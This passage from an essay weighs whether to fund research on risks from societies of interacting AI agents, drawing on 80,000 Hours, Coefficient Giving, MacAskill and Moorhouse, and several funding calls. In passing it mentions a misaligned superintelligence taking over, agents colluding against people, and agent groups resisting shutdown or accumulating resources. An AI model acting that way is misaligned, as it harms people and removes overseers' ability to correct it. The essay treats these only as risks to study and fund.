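*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. This matters in the worked example, where B wins only because few people work on it. The example also favors B by assuming that both problems are equally tractable. A new field may lack the laboratories, trained staff and working methods that a billion-dollar field has. If 1% more spending removed only 0.01% of B, B would fall to half of A's value even at a probability of 0.5%.

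On the other hand, a problem nobody has tried to solve may be easier than it looks. Coefficient Giving reports that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can go especially far. It now gives tractability somewhat less weight, because a problem that looks hopeless may become solvable within a few years. One example it gives is its early support for campaigns to allow more housing, which have since won major changes in New York and California.

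Coefficient Giving now gives importance significantly more weight than it used to. This doesn't help much with agent societies, because their importance depends on a probability that nobody knows. Lead poisoning, another of its causes, is much easier to judge. It kills over 1.5 million people a year and used to attract only $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a study found that lead levels in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. There is no comparable count of people harmed by agents' enforcement, and no remedy with a measured effect.

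How broadly a problem is defined can also change its ranking. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, usually looks better than a broad one, such as global health. Someone could inflate B's ranking by counting only research on agents that punish one another when judging neglectedness, but every possible harm from AI agents when judging importance. Payment companies that build ways to identify agents are also working indirectly on part of the problem. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers its estimate of tractability instead.

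### Can the work wait?

The formula doesn't account for when a risk would arise. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers an argument for leaving nearly every distant AI problem until later. On this argument, if the first superintelligent AI doesn't share people's goals, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it does share them, people can ask it to solve the rest. Either way, the only problem to work on now is alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

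MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. They would mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences, though they want a few people to become experts in these fields now. But they give several reasons why other work can't wait, and most of these apply to societies of agents.

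A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. For example, companies could hand a marketplace's disputes to AI judges years before any AI could design a trustworthy court. Early choices can also last. The most recent major international agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and a standard for identifying agents could last as long if everyone came to depend on it. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the negotiations much, since people would still have to agree.

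Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. Similarly, while several companies that run markets for agents still have a chance of becoming dominant, each might accept a rule that lets outsiders inspect every company's register of cheats, but the eventual winner would have less reason to agree.

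Early work can also make later AI more useful. For instance, people could start keeping good records of disputes between agents, and researchers could later use those records to test AI judges. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend early technical infrastructure for agents, which they compare with the protocols that shaped the internet.

A better AI could probably finish the mathematics of group goals more cheaply than people can today. Deciding who may appeal against an agent's ruling is harder to postpone, because the people who profit from the first system will resist changing it. In the worked example, if there were an 80% chance that later AI would do B's work in time at almost no cost, spending $1 million on B now would be worth 10 units instead of 50. That would be no better than spending it on A, if A's work couldn't wait.

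Lock-in affects both importance and timing. If risk A would cause 50 years of harm and risk B would keep a harmful rule in place for 5,000 years, B could be 100 times as bad. But B's duration doesn't make it worse than human extinction, which is permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very stable society might arise without a deliberate plan, if the world's values settled once technology stopped changing, people stopped dying of old age, and anyone could easily give AI any goal. They also allow that people might reach fairly similar views after enough thought, in which case early choices would matter less.

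### Paying to find out

Research on B can be worth funding even when A looks better. Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks there is a 10% chance that B's probability is 0.5% and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%. An extra million spent on B does 5.9 units of good on average, while an extra million spent on A does 10. Without further information, the funder should spend everything on A, which would do about 100 units of good.

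Suppose a $1 million study could reveal B's true probability. There is a one in ten chance that it would find the higher figure, in which case spending the remaining $9 million on B would do about 320 units of good, allowing for diminishing returns. Otherwise, spending it on A would do 90 units. The average is about 113 units, so the study is worth its price. It could miss a real danger a little over half the time and still be worth funding, provided it never raised a false alarm.

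No actual study could settle the probability like this, but repeating the main experiments on successively stronger models would show whether the worrying results grow or disappear. A result is worth much less if no funder would change its plans because of it.

The value of work that also helps with nearer problems depends less on the unknown probability of the distant risk. For example, ways to identify agents would help victims of fraud even if agents never set up a court of their own. But such work is often the least neglected. Businesses have their own reasons to pay for protection against fraud, so charitable money may add little.

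### What funders and researchers have chosen

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity behind Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy of risks, funds research on how AI agents cooperate and fail to cooperate. It acknowledged in *New Report* (2025) that most of the dangers in the taxonomy had not yet emerged. It considers this research urgent anyway because it expects large numbers of interacting agents to become normal soon, and developers still test their systems in isolation.

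The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave high priority to two of six areas, which were measuring agents' ability to cooperate and their tendency to do so. The foundation prefers projects about agents with different objectives because it thinks the most important failures happen among such agents. It avoids research that would probably happen soon without its money, and research that relies on features of today's models that later ones may lack. Its grants until then ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000.

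The foundation placed goals that emerge only in a group in a lower-priority area, although the subject is potentially very important. It ranked the area lower because it expected it to be hard to learn anything there about advanced AI, as it explained in its outline, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*.

By June 2026 the subject had become more prominent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced up to $10 million for research on agents that belong to different owners. (Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA is a British government research agency.) The call covers realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, stronger systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight. *The Science of Agent Networks*, which describes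 the second area, emphasises groups that behave like a single agent. The funders want tests of whether such groups resist being shut down or accumulate resources, and better definitions of a group's goals, since some existing definitions would require more observations than anyone could make. Several funders wrote the call, so the change of emphasis may not be the foundation's alone.

They expect markets to solve some of the problems and leave others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, turns this into a selection rule called "philanthropic fit". Applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to do the work, which is essentially a test of neglectedness. The call excludes research that advocates particular laws, so it can fund a better register of cheats but not a campaign to give people a right of appeal.

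The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preventing destructive conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. It argues in its research agenda that the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the parties become more powerful. AI may also change how well the parties can make binding promises, alter themselves and predict one another. The centre considers the possible consequences serious enough to justify research now, even though nobody knows when such AI will arrive or what form it will take.

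The centre's broader purpose is to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, which its researchers call *s-risks*. Threats especially concern them because an agent could threaten to cause suffering and then do it. One proposal in the agenda is *surrogate goals*, in which an agent would also care about something harmless so that an extortionist would threaten that instead of people. Someone who considers suffering on an enormous scale ten times worse than extinction would multiply B's importance by ten. In the worked example, that would restore B's lead at a probability of 0.05%, so two people who agree on every probability could still rank the risks differently.

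The same concern can favour a policy that other researchers fear. The centre's agenda notes that a world with one dominant power might seem to have less conflict than one with several, but adds that international relations research complicates the picture. The Google DeepMind researchers, however, want to stop anyone from gaining that much power over a market of agents.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists institutions for AI agents among its research priorities, such as markets adapted to AI traders, systems for reputation and mediation, and Hadfield's model specification institutions. More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials contributed to the list, which followed a meeting in May. They hope these institutions will reward trustworthy agents and prevent people from gradually losing influence, but they are unsure whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

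The document lists these institutions, but its summary gives most urgency to the misuse of AI, to powerful models that anyone can download and modify, and to AI that can evade or undermine oversight. The contributors also disagree about how to rank the research objectives, so the document is better evidence that experts take agent institutions seriously than that they prioritize them over other work.

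The consensus gives a practical reason for some of this work that is easy to overlook when using the three factors. Rival companies and countries lose little by sharing safety standards, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. The consensus places common protocols for agents in this category. Such cooperation makes a problem more tractable without any new scientific discovery.

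### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Multiplying probability by harm can produce absurd results. Suppose someone claims that a rule for AI agents has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion future people. The expected benefit is a million lives, more than nearly any charity could offer, and anyone could claim a greater benefit for another rule by assuming a larger future population.

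Risk B, at 0.5%, is a different case, since people routinely insure against less likely events. But the chance that a particular grant prevents the disaster is much smaller. In the example, it is 1 in 20,000 for $1 million spent on B and 1 in 100,000 for the same amount spent on A. A donor who dislikes long odds therefore has more reason to avoid funding work on A, the well-known risk.

One rule is to ignore any chance below, say, 1 in 10,000. This would reject each of these grants on its own but might accept 100 of them as a single programme, which makes little sense. Another approach is to distrust large estimates that have little evidence behind them. 80,000 Hours starts by assuming that a project isn't very effective and becomes more optimistic only as evidence comes in. It sometimes scores one problem as 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it doesn't believe differences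 that large.

This second approach handles agent societies better. Theory and simulated markets both support the claim that punishment can keep a bad rule in place, so it deserves some weight. There is much less support for the claim that agents will lock in a harmful order for millions of years, and the vast number of future people it would affect doesn't make up for that.

### Not knowing which way the effects go

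Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for situations in which nobody can tell whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad overall. Research on cooperation between agents is a clear example, because better ways to make promises could prevent a war between AI systems or help them collude against people.

Suppose there is a 55% chance that spending $1 million on B cuts the risk by 1% of its current level, and a 45% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected cut is then 0.1% instead of 1%, so the expected good falls from 50 units to 5. Doubt about the direction of an effect can therefore matter as much as a tenfold error in the risk's probability.

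Leaving agents to develop unguided also has distant effects that nobody can predict, as does everyday charity, so refusing to act doesn't solve the problem. It is more useful to prefer work that people can reverse or whose first effects they can observe. A trial that lets people appeal against one marketplace's decisions meets both conditions, so it should rank above a permanent worldwide system for enforcing agents' promises, which meets neither and could contain mistakes that are impossible to undo.

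### People who need help now

Money spent on a hypothetical society of agents can't help people who are already suffering, some of them because of AI. The Singapore Consensus reports a large increase in fake sexual images made without consent, and cases in which chatbots supported vulnerable people's harmful beliefs. Researchers who work on present harms also get quick feedback on which remedies work.

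80,000 Hours argues that society greatly undervalues future generations, who can't vote or buy anything, so a donor who cares about them can find good opportunities that others have missed. This argument will convince only people who share its values. A less contentious answer is that a group of funders doesn't have to choose a single problem. Coefficient Giving, for example, divides its money among approaches that rest on different moral views. Funding for agent societies is also still small. The joint call offers up to $10 million, less than a quarter of the $42 million that Coefficient Giving's lead fund spent in its first year.

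The Singapore Consensus adds that dealing with today's AI harms teaches people how to handle larger ones. For example, a working system for reporting fraud by agents could later help people notice agents that wrongly exclude a supplier. This is a reason to start with the reporting system, but a much weaker reason to fund theories about agents a century from now.

### How fast will AI advance?

The ranking also depends on when AI will overtake people at most work, and nobody knows that date either. For illustration, suppose the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 is between 35% and 65%.

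Slow research on agent societies would then lose much of its value. Projects in the joint call last one or two years, so many would finish in late 2027 or in 2028. If AI overtaking the experts before 2028 made a project useless, the project's expected good would fall from 50 units to between 17.5 and 32.5. This probably exaggerates the loss, since people could still use a finished standard or test afterwards. On such a short timeline, the first priority would be to keep control of the leading AI systems. For agent societies, adopting simple protections that already exist would make more sense than starting a long research programme.

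A fast transition makes some work easier to postpone and other work more urgent. AI systems might soon take over the theoretical research, but legislatures wouldn't necessarily pass laws any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians' terms last for years, so the people in office when the transition begins may still be there to make the main decisions.

AI could also keep improving quickly but change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. In that case, businesses might take many years to let agents deal freely with strangers. Researchers could then study real markets before deciding how much to spend on B, and long projects would have time to produce results.

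A slower transition could make B more or less likely, so it doesn't necessarily make B less important. Agents with different owners would have more time to develop shared norms, and a bad standard would have more time to become entrenched, but people would also have more chances to correct it.

Some protections are worth having whether the transition takes two years or 20. The Singapore Consensus made society's resilience a separate category in 2026, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A way for people to challenge agents' decisions and recover their losses would be one such protection, although in two years there might be time to set it up in only a few markets.
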